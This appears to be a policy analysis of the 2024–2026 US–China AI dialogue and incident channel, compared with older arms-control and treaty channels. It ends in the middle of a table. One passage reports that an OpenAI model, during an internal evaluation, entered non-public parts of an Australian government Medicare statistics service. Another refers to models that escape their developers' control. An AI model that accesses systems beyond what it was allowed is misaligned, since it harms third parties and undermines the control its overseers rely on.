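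Xi visited the White House on 24 September. Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought Washington might delay the arms package because he and Trump planned to meet twice more that year. Wu (2026), in *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled*, reported that Taiwan's defence minister said his government had received no notice of a change in American policy and was still discussing individual deals. The package was still stalled in early November.

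Beijing therefore seems to have gained more on arms sales while meeting the Americans than by refusing to meet them. The White House has not said that the summits caused the delay, and Trump may have wanted concessions on trade or Iran in return. But a president preparing for a summit has a reason to avoid angering his guest, and that reason disappears once China has cancelled the talks. The calm in the maritime channel may also depend on the delay, since the second package has not yet been approved.

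Nuclear talks may return in a different form. On 19 November 2026, while the maritime delegates were meeting in Shanghai, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The four-point text does not mention Taiwan or set conditions for the dialogue. It also does not specify when the dialogue will start, which officials will take part or how often they will meet.

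## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, 2024–2026

The United States and China have taken their talks on AI further than those on nuclear weapons. Officials met to discuss AI risks in 2024 and again in September 2026, when the two governments agreed on a standing dialogue and an incident channel. But they have published very little about how either will work, and an earlier attempt at a dialogue lapsed after one meeting.

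### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to reopen the military channels. They also said that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department leading the American side. The talks were meant to compare how the two governments understood the risks and planned to address them, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024).

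Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch in which Washington sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. Its description of the delegations is only partly right, because Beijing also sent agencies with technical knowledge. A second White House statement lists China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the participants.

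The mismatch had more to do with who was in charge. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on AI governance. In the newsletter's view, Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had seen climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk. The comparison is not reassuring, since China suspended the climate talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

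The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips. The delegates issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects or rules. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest. The two governments later agreed to hold a second round, but there is no public record that they held one before Biden left office.

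### A statement on nuclear weapons, then a lapse

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But China had confirmed four months earlier that it was refusing further nuclear consultations, so the officials who might have worked out what this principle meant were not meeting.

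The two governments still had to work out what human control meant. An officer who has minutes to approve a launch because an AI system has reported an incoming attack is formally in control, but may do little more than accept the system's report. The announcement did not address such cases, and it gave neither government a way to check what the other did.

Many people expected Trump to restart the AI talks after he returned to office in January 2025, but his administration showed little enthusiasm, according to Geopolitechs. The two governments' dealings on AI centred on chip export controls and access to computing power. Some Chinese scholars still wanted the official talks to resume. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for their revival, according to *China US launch AI dialogue* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

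No agreement required another meeting, so the dialogue could end simply because a new administration had other priorities. Neither government appears to have stopped it in protest.

### From Beijing to Manhattan, 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced it, but Trump and Bessent had both discussed the idea on television.

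Trump and Bessent seemed to want different things. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent told CNBC that the governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent's aim was narrower and easier for Beijing to share, because it did not require either government to restrain its own companies.

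In July, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American side at talks in September. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, doubted that a first meeting would solve any major problems. He expected the delegates to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

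The talks took place in Manhattan, four days before Xi's visit to the White House. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, and the proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the AI discussion was part of the two governments' consultations on economic and trade issues. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue between the two sides, so Beijing was apparently not counting the Geneva meeting.

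### Two texts of one agreement

On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They urged the two governments to make a habit of talking before they needed to. Late that night the White House posted its account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which announced a dialogue and an incident channel. Xinhua published China's official account, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on 26 September.

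| Term | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The difference in names may matter. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and does not mention such an agreement. Neither text makes clear whether Washington uses the new term for all AI or only for the most advanced systems. If it covers all AI, the two texts describe the same channel. Otherwise, Beijing could send a warning about an event that Washington thinks falls outside the arrangement.

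The Chinese text also does not specify how often the dialogue should meet, which agencies should attend or whether either side can call a meeting. The 1972 memorandum that set up the Standing Consultative Commission covered all three in some form. Even the 1998 US–China maritime agreement, which is easy to evade, provides for a meeting every year. The two governments have promised only one exchange in the AI dialogue, so after November either could decline to schedule another without breaking its word.

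A separate paragraph of the Chinese text commits the two militaries to concluding a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also treated this as separate. A military accident involving AI could therefore fall under both arrangements, and the published texts don't specify which one officials should use.

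Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon wrote on X that Washington was committed to talking, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China has long wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. A bilateral channel lets the two governments set that disagreement aside, at least until one of them proposes including other countries.

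### What Bessent described

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected officials to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control of the technology. Each government would also be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident.

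He said the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", and the plans included no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). More than six weeks after the summit, the governments were still planning the alert channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). No public statement shows that either has used it.

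In early October, the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss at November's AI dialogue"), which cited people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. They said time had been very short in September, so the governments planned to take up specific problems in November. This probably explains why the September texts contain so little detail.

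The article suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what consequences would follow if one side failed to report. Those consequences made the Chinese proposals more demanding than anything Bessent described in public. The article also called for China to participate fully in discussions of AI and for more countries to have a voice, which is close to what Kratsios had rejected a few days earlier.

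### What remains unpublished

A week after Bessent's speech, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger a warning or what should follow one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Who staffs the AI channel will affect how quickly a warning gets through. The United States and Russia send their missile launch notices through permanent offices. If the AI channel connects two senior officials, a warning may have to wait until the official receiving it is willing to take the call, as the Pentagon found after the balloon shootdown in 2023.

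The officials who run the channel will also depend on companies to report incidents. An AI developer will often be the first to notice that one of its models has done something dangerous, and its government can't warn the other until the developer reports it. Bessent said in May that all of American AI companies' work with the government on safety had been voluntary. Unless that changes, an American company could delay a warning or decide that an event was not worth reporting.

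The threshold is just as uncertain. According to Stan, Bessent's September proposal covered incidents that count as national security threats. Bessent's November speech referred to serious incidents, and Yuyuan Tantian wrote of models that escape or that their developers can no longer control. These descriptions overlap but don't cover the same events. It was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

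An event from June 2026 shows how hard it is to decide which incidents to report. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The event arguably meets the Chinese description, since an American company's model had entered a system it should not have. But the system belonged to a third country and the known harm was small, so American officials could reasonably have decided that the event did not threaten national security and that they had nothing to report to Beijing.

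It is also unclear what the recipient of a warning may do with it. It might ask for technical details, demand that the developer shut the model down or just take note. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought that cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could hinder even that.

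### The exchange due in November

There is no public record that the November exchange took place. On 29 September, a Chinese government spokesperson had said that China would maintain exchanges through the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But when a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible Chinese department, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

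The governments had still announced no date by 17 November. On 24 November, a caption to an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on the Chinese news site Caixin described the next exchange as set for that month. The two sides could have met without announcing it, either in the last days of November or earlier, or they could have missed the date. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because neither government had published a schedule.

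Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both favored "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on its security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

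The next day, Bessent reported a more specific result, telling CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying at one point that the agreement covers "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that it covers only "major" military actions. The first version would apply to a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Either would go beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. However, Bessent presented it as an agreement between the presidents and gave no sign that experts had met to define it.

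Officials could arguably count the Shenzhen conversation as the promised exchange, since neither of the September texts specifies who has to take part. But it would be a poor substitute, because the presidents spoke for about an hour on subjects that included trade, energy and Iran, and could hardly have settled which incidents to report and how quickly.

### No limits to check

When American and Soviet delegates argued about the Krasnoyarsk radar, they could point to an article of the ABM Treaty. The United States and China have no agreement that limits how powerful an AI model may be or how much computing power a company may use to train one, or that specifies what testing must come before release. An American official who suspected that a Chinese laboratory was training a dangerous model could express concern but could not call it a violation.

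The statements about human control are the closest the two governments have come to a shared rule. But they are political statements that define no terms and provide for no data exchanges or inspections. Human control is also hard to observe from outside, because a satellite can photograph a radar but cannot show whether an officer or a computer program chose a target.

The AI dialogue is therefore more like the strategic stability talks that Washington paused in 2022 than like New START's commission. Delegates can describe their own policies and ask about the other side's, but neither side has to answer. The incident channel lets either government send a warning, but no published text requires one. A government that kept quiet about a runaway model might be reckless, but it would not be breaking the September agreement as published.

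This could change if the two sides adopted the reporting rules that Yuyuan Tantian described. A duty to report certain incidents within a set time would be the first AI obligation between them that either could accuse the other of breaking. It would be difficult to enforce, because a government that receives no warning may never learn that there was an incident.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

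In 2024 the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese one. By September 2026 the economic teams had taken over. Bessent, who leads the American side on AI, was also negotiating on trade. Officials held the AI talks during the eighth round of trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry announced both sets of results together. Mao's answer in October suggests that the Chinese foreign ministry no longer runs the dialogue.

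The AI dialogue is linked to trade through the officials involved and their schedules. The Chinese text lists trade as its fifth item and AI as its seventh, and neither item makes one conditional on the other. Officials could therefore move the AI dialogue to another department without changing the agreement.

For now the arrangement has a practical advantage, because the economic teams meet often and have a direct line to both presidents, while a separate AI dialogue had already faded once for lack of interest. The economic teams may also be better matched than the delegations in Geneva were, although a tariff expert is no more likely than a diplomat to know how to test an AI model. However, if the economic talks broke down over tariffs, the AI dialogue could be left without a venue, even if neither government wanted to stop it.

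Trade has also moved faster than the AI dialogue. The September summit endorsed both the dialogue and a Board of Trade. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry said a working group on farm goods would meet soon. George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and both sides might want to start with something easy.

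### Chips, copying and tariffs

The hardest of the shared disputes is over chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including access through computing power rented from overseas data centres. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for it as they tried to build their own supply. The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the new restrictions, which suggests that Beijing was willing to keep talking.

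Experts disagree about whether to keep chips out of the AI talks, as Bessent's September proposal did. Triolo thinks tighter chip export controls and public accusations will make technical safety discussions harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Washington consider loosening the controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports both views. Such a deal might produce real limits on AI, but it would give each side a reason to abandon them if the other changed its chip policy.

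Washington also accuses Chinese entities of copying American AI. A memo by Kratsios described "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), published during the May visit. This complicates Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices, because useful advice on how to test a model may reveal something about how its developer built it or where it is weak. American companies will not want to share that with people they suspect of stealing from them.

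The accusation could affect the incident channel too. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. If American officials reported such an attack through the channel, Beijing might read it as a charge against a Chinese company instead of a warning about a shared danger.

The tariff dispute has the nearest deadline, since the two governments' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. They have proposed lower tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from each other but have not completed the cuts. AsiaOne reported that the cuts and the truce would probably be left to Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bessent will therefore be negotiating over tariffs in the same weeks that he has to get the AI dialogue started.

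## What separates the channels that kept meeting from those that stopped

The AI dialogue between the United States and China has not yet been through a serious political crisis, so the table compares eleven episodes from older channels that have. "Publicity" describes how visible the meeting, exchange or halt was at the time.

| Crisis | Channel | Legal basis | Who wanted to protest | What else it could cut | Publicity | Did it meet? | Length of break |
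|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 1980 | US–Soviet commission | Two sessions a year | US | Grain, technology, Olympics | Low | Yes | None |
| Afghanistan, 1980 | US–Soviet naval review | Annual review | US | The same, plus hospitality | Low | Yes | None |
| Airliner and missile deployments, 1983 | US–Soviet commission | Two sessions a year | US over the airliner, USSR over the missiles | USSR: talks on new limits | Press leaks about the radar | Yes | None |
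| Nicholson shooting, 1985 | US–Soviet naval review | Annual review | US, then USSR | US: trade visits, receptions | Press reports | No | Unknown |
| Taiwan arms sales, 2007 | US–China maritime meeting | Annual meeting, easy to skip | China | Port visits | Limited | No | About 4 months |
| Crimea, 2014 | New START commission | Two sessions a year | US and Russia | Summits, military cooperation | Brief official notices | Yes | None |
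| Ukraine, 2022 | New START commission | Two sessions a year | Russia | Few contacts left | Dates announced | No | Never resumed |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | US–China maritime meetings | Annual meeting, easy to skip | China | Climate, crime and drug cooperation | Halt announced | No | 20 months |
| Taiwan arms sales, 2024 | US–China nuclear consultations | None | China | Other military talks | Halt confirmed | No | No second round |
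| Kashmir attack and fighting, 2025 | India–Pakistan nuclear lists | Exchange every 1 January | Both | Trade, visas, embassy staff | Exchange announced, lists secret | Yes | None |
| Kashmir attack, 2025 | Indus commission | One meeting a year | India | Trade, visas, embassy staff | Halt announced | No | Last met May 2022 |

Eleven episodes are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent, since six involve Washington and Moscow and three involve Beijing. Secrecy probably skews the selection too, because a government that halts a channel in protest usually says so publicly, while a commission that quietly lapses or survives may leave no public record. The most useful comparisons are therefore those in which most circumstances stayed the same.

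### Three close comparisons

In January 1980, Carter put ratification of SALT II on hold but let the Standing Consultative Commission keep meeting. The White House (1980) said he still believed ratification was in the national interest, but that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made Senate consideration "inappropriate at this time". This may suggest that private meetings under an existing agreement can survive a crisis that stops a public vote on a new one.

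However, SALT II was already in trouble, and Carter may have given up a vote he was going to lose. Early in his presidency the Senate had confirmed Paul Warnke as chief arms negotiator by only 58 votes to 40, short of the two-thirds that a treaty needs. Everard quotes Edward Rowny, a general who opposed the treaty, as saying that Afghanistan gave Carter "an easy way for him to recognise the obvious". Another opponent, Eugene Rostow, claimed to have had the treaty beaten by mid-August 1979. Both men had reason to exaggerate their success, but The New York Times' *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (1980) shows that others shared their view at the time.

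Other arms control talks are a better comparison, because they were not waiting for a Senate vote. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI*, the negotiations on anti-satellite weapons and conventional arms sales mostly ended in early 1980. Those talks were private too, so privacy alone cannot explain why the commission lasted. One difference is that the commission had agreements in force to look after. But the invasion may only have ended talks that were already weak. In Brzezinski's list of decisions, the Indian Ocean talks were to "remain moribund".

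The New START commission operated under the same treaty and had the same duty to meet in 2014 and 2022. TASS's *Russia, US agree on number of missile test-launches with telemetric exchange* reports that the commission's seventh session opened on 18 February 2014, nine days before armed men seized Crimea's parliament. The next session was therefore the first test of whether the commission would keep meeting during the crisis, and the delegates kept to their schedule.

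Both sides had other contacts to cut in 2014. Washington had suspended military cooperation by early March, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Mulls Ban on U.S. Nuclear Arms Inspections* (2014). Seven governments moved the G8 summit from Sochi to Brussels, the Arms Control Association reported. By November 2022, Washington had cut off most dialogue with Moscow, according to Bloomberg (2022), so the commission was one of the few contacts left for Russia to cancel. But by then Washington was also arming Ukraine on a large scale, and both countries had finished their reductions. A duty to meet was not enough to keep the channel open, but we can't tell from this comparison which of the other differences mattered most.

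India and Pakistan come closest to a controlled experiment. During the same crisis, treaties required them to exchange lists and hold a river meeting every year, and they only exchanged the lists. Pakistan's foreign ministry announced the exchange at a briefing on 1 January 2026. At the same briefing, its spokesman complained that India had given no notice of the Dulhasti Stage-II hydropower project and asked India to answer the Indus commissioner's questions (The Standard, 2026). The Express Tribune (2026) called the exchange "a rare surviving mechanism of engagement".

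General hostility cannot explain the difference, because it affected both channels. The exchange of lists may have continued either because it needs no meeting or because both countries depend on it, whereas mainly Pakistan needs the river commission. This case cannot separate the two explanations.

### What a treaty can arrange

The meeting or exchange took place in five of the eight episodes in which a treaty or memorandum clearly required it. Talks stopped in all three US–China episodes, where the duty was weak or absent. This suggests that binding duties help, but China ordered all three halts, so they may reflect its habits more than the wording of its agreements.

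Officials did not always think about their duty to meet. In the March 1981 memos in the Reagan Library file, officials who opposed delaying the US–Soviet commission's session did not argue that the United States was obliged to attend. A nine-week delay would not have broken the rule of two sessions a year, so they had little reason to mention the obligation. In 1980, by contrast, a legal adviser's warning that Moscow could call a delay a breach helped keep the naval review on schedule.

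When a treaty requires the parties to meet, each side can also call the other's absence a violation. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) lists Russia's failure to convene the treaty's commission since 2022 among Russia's breaches, but the accusation did not bring the Russian delegates back.

Messages on a fixed schedule last longer than meetings, but they can stop too. Russia kept sending New START notifications for about sixteen months after the commission's last session. By Pakistan's account, India sent river data for about fifteen months after the Indus commissioners last met. Both governments had lost interest in the meetings before they stopped the messages. The nuclear lists and missile launch notices have lasted because the sender also benefits from them.

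An agreed venue helps mainly against spillover. Russia's objection to Geneva helped delay the New START commission in 2022, and naming a second city in the treaty might have saved some months. But Moscow called off the session even after the two governments agreed on Cairo.

An agenda can be an obstacle in the same way. The US–Soviet commission never had a fixed one, according to the Los Angeles Times, so neither government could stay away because the agenda was unsettled. Before the planned Cairo meeting, the two sides had not fully agreed on a programme. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Ryabkov mentioned this when he explained the postponement, but said it was perhaps not "a key component". Without the dispute over the agenda, Russia would have had one less pretext, but it probably would have postponed the meeting anyway.

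### Privacy and staff

Privacy does not seem to explain which channels kept meeting. The US–Soviet commission worked in private, which probably made its discussions easier, but the US–China maritime talks are also private and Beijing has halted them repeatedly. India and Pakistan announce their exchange of lists to the press and have carried it out every year.

The 1981 memos suggest that publicity can even protect a channel. Schweitzer and Kraemer expected that staying away would draw attention to a commission few people had heard of, and thought it could also endanger allied support for new American missiles in Europe. At a ministerial meeting in May 1980, British and French representatives had wanted pressure on Moscow over Afghanistan but also continued dialogue on arms control, according to the European history archive CVCE.

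Moscow and Beijing had the opposite incentive in 2022, because they wanted people to notice their protests. Washington had announced the Cairo session three weeks earlier, so cancelling it the day before made the protest more visible. Publicity therefore helps a channel only if the government thinking of halting it expects to be blamed.

The delegates' occupation seems to matter less. Naval officers ran the review that failed in 1985 and the maritime talks that China halted, and water specialists ran the Indus commission. Ordinary embassy staff deliver the nuclear lists. Professional respect may help delegates solve problems once they meet, but in each of these halts it did not stop their political superiors, or their own service, from blocking the meetings.

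### What a halt costs the government that orders it

A government with many other ways to protest can leave its compliance channel alone. Washington had many in January 1980. An options paper published by the State Department has more than forty headings, including a military alert, fishing rights and more arms for countries near the Soviet Union. It includes SALT II and several arms control negotiations, but its table of contents does not mention the Standing Consultative Commission.

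However, having other options does not by itself protect a channel. In August 2022 China cut climate, crime and drug cooperation together with the maritime meetings. India had other measures available in 2025 and used the river treaty as well. A government with few alternatives may be more likely to target a channel, as in Russia's case, but a government with many still needs a reason to leave it alone.

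Some channels may have kept meeting because both sides still wanted the limits, though this doesn't fit every case. It fits 1980 well, since both governments continued to observe SALT II for years although it never took effect, according to the Atomic Archive. But Russia stopped the New START commission while promising to keep the treaty's central limits. The United States announced in 1986 that the SALT II limits no longer bound it, yet it still sent delegates to the US–Soviet commission until at least 1988.

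More precisely, for a channel to keep meeting, each side must expect to lose something by halting it. In 1980 the United States would have lost Soviet notices about dismantled weapons. In 2014 the United States and Russia each still had to monitor the other's force reductions, and halting the commission would have endangered that monitoring. India would lose protection if it withheld its list of nuclear facilities, but it loses little by ignoring Pakistan's questions about rivers. A loss of reputation can count too, as it did for Reagan's advisers.

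This explanation can easily become circular if the only evidence that a government valued a channel is that it kept attending. Evidence from before the crisis is better. India was asking to renegotiate the Indus treaty before the 2025 attack, and Russia had sent no notice of an inspection in the United States since February 2020. Kurt Campbell argued in 2014 that China saw less value than the United States in talks to prevent naval crises. In all three cases there were signs of weak interest before the halt, although the evidence on China is an American official's interpretation of Chinese motives.

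The condition does not explain what happened in 1985, when a dispute about dinners and sightseeing stopped the two navies' review. Both navies valued the review, and both governments immediately said they wanted a new date.

### Does design add anything?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that design hardly matters, because channels survive as long as both governments want them. Two governments that want a lasting arrangement are also more likely to write a firm duty to meet, so good rules would be a sign of that commitment and not the reason the channel survived. The New START commission's record supports this argument. Under identical rules, the delegates held regular sessions for more than five years after one crisis and none after the other.

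The pandemic is the clearest evidence against the strong form of this view. The United States and Russia both wanted New START and extended it in February 2021. Neither was staying away from meetings in protest, but the commission went almost 23 months without a session, while notifications continued throughout. Since interest was constant, whether an activity continued depended on whether it required people to travel.

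That shows that design can help protect a channel from spillover, but not that it can protect one from a deliberate protest. The best example for protests is the legal adviser's warning before the 1980 naval review. The rule strengthened the position of officials who already had an interest in meeting, but it did not create that interest.

Governments are rarely united, which leaves room for rules to matter. The Arms Control Association's *Top Russian Official Backs New START* reports that the Republican-led House of Representatives passed legislation in four consecutive years that would have threatened American implementation of the treaty. American inspections and commission sessions continued. Similarly, *Memorandum From Roger Molander, James Thomson, and Fritz Ermath* (1980) explains that White House staff were still preparing a review of policy on SALT II ratification in June 1980.

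Internal records could help determine whether channels kept meeting because of their design or because both sides wanted them to. Such records might show officials dropping a planned halt because of a rule, as the American naval papers do. Russian files on the Cairo decision would be especially valuable because they might show whether anyone in Moscow raised the duty to meet, but Russia is unlikely to open them soon.

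Researchers could also look for a channel whose rules changed while relations stayed much the same. The US–China maritime talks are a partial example. From late 2014 the delegates had new rules on safe behaviour to review, and Beijing still cancelled their meetings in 2022. But the two governments had never made the meetings harder to skip, so the case provides little evidence about whether a firmer duty to meet would have helped.

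A channel's rules might affect how long a break lasts even if they cannot prevent one. When Haig delayed the 1981 session, he proposed a new date, and the commission met on that date. Moscow promised to propose new dates after postponing the Cairo session but never did. Haig's choice may only show that Washington already meant to return. Requiring a new date with every postponement would test whether a government means to return, because one that ignored the rule would quickly reveal its intentions.

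On current evidence, a channel's design probably matters most when a government is divided or only mildly tempted to stay away. It does little to keep a government attending if its leaders have decided they want the meetings to stop.

### When a halt wins a concession

Scholars usually use "issue linkage" to describe cooperative bargaining rather than boycotts. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, defines it as negotiating several issues together for joint settlement. He found that in European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, offers to include trade made agreement more likely. This result does not apply directly to a government that halts a compliance channel, because that government is taking away an existing benefit instead of offering a new one.

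Halting a channel is closer to the punishments described in *Linkage Politics*, a theoretical article in which a breach in one area can trigger a breakdown of cooperation in another. The threat of losing cooperation in both areas can make both sides comply. But if a government has to carry out the threat, deterrence has already failed, and cooperation suffers in both.

Successful threats are hard to see in this record. If fear of losing the maritime talks had ever stopped Washington from approving an arms sale, no sale or halt would have followed, and the case would not be in the table. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) lists five difficulties in measuring the effect of linkage, including the basic problem of identifying when linkage has occurred. The record may therefore make linkage look less effective than it is.

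The halts in the table have nevertheless achieved very little. China's halt did not end American arms sales to Taiwan, Russia's cancellation of the Cairo session did not end American support for Ukraine, and India has not said that Pakistan has met its condition on terrorism.

India's failure so far to get what it asked for on the Indus is the most instructive, because its position was unusually strong. Rowan (2024), in *Effective climate clubs require ambition, leverage and insulation*, argues that countries using trade penalties to change others' climate policies need ambitious policies of their own, leverage over the laggards and protection from retaliation. A country can have leverage without protection, or the reverse, but India largely had both on the Indus because it is upstream and does not need Pakistan's data.

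India's demand may lack the credibility that linkage needs. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, argues that linkage helped overcome domestic resistance to freer farm trade by widening what was at stake in the talks, and that international institutions made the linkage more credible. No international institution backs India's demand. India alone judges whether Pakistan has complied, and it also wants a different treaty, so Pakistan cannot be confident that a concession would bring the commission back.

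Davis's argument also suggests why technical channels give little leverage over large political questions. Linkage works better when the people who would lose from a breakdown can influence the disputed policy. American naval officers value the maritime talks, but they do not decide which weapons Taiwan may buy.

Pressure worked better over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which Moscow offered to dismantle after the United States threatened to declare it a material breach. The American demand concerned the treaty in dispute and a particular building, and Moscow could meet it. Changes in Soviet policy under Gorbachev may have helped, but the United States kept the commission open while it applied pressure.

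Economic theory offers some reasons to keep agreements apart. According to *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, linking issues helps when they are separate or can substitute for each other, because spare enforcement power in one can support the other. Linking does harm when the issues are complements, and governments may then do better to delegate them to independent agencies with different objectives. Compliance information and crisis management are arguably complements, since knowing what the other side has deployed is more valuable when war seems possible. The naval talks resembled such delegation, but Weinberger could overrule the Navy in 1985, so the Navy was not as independent as the theory requires.

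In another model, Vaaßen finds that linkage becomes relatively less likely when shocks affect several issues at once. This may help explain why governments keep most of their agreements separate. A war or a Taiwan crisis is such a shock, and linked arrangements could fail together when governments most need some of them to work.

Governments seem to object to linking arms control to other disputes mainly when another government does it. In February 1981 the Soviet news agency TASS made a similar case, complaining that Washington's policy of combining all problems into one "will allow none of them to be solved", according to a translation in the Reagan Library file. In 2022, however, a Russian official said that arms control was not immune to other events.

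When a channel stops, the loss of information comes sooner and is more certain than any concession. Washington was left with doubts about Russian warhead numbers, and Pakistan has to guess why the flow of the Chenab changes. A halt can also start a new dispute. The Indus treaty has become a focus of tension since India put it in abeyance, according to an August brief by ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. Pakistan has issued a military threat over the treaty, and India has warned of "painful consequences".

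## How a US–China AI channel would fare in a Taiwan or trade crisis

The September 2026 summit launched the AI dialogue but left the disputes over Taiwan and technology unresolved, as ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted. Either dispute could become a crisis while the dialogue is still new. The table gives the most likely outcomes in three such crises under the present arrangement and under a hypothetical separate one.

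Economic officials currently run the dialogue, and neither government has said publicly who answers the incident channel. Under a separate arrangement, the AI talks would have their own heads of delegation and calendar. A duty office in each capital would take warnings at any hour. On fixed dates, each side would also send a short message to name its duty officers, test the line and summarize incidents already public. The current arrangement has no known routine exchange of this kind that a crisis could interrupt.

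| Crisis | Dialogue now | Incident channel now | Separate dialogue | Separate duty offices | Fixed-date messages |
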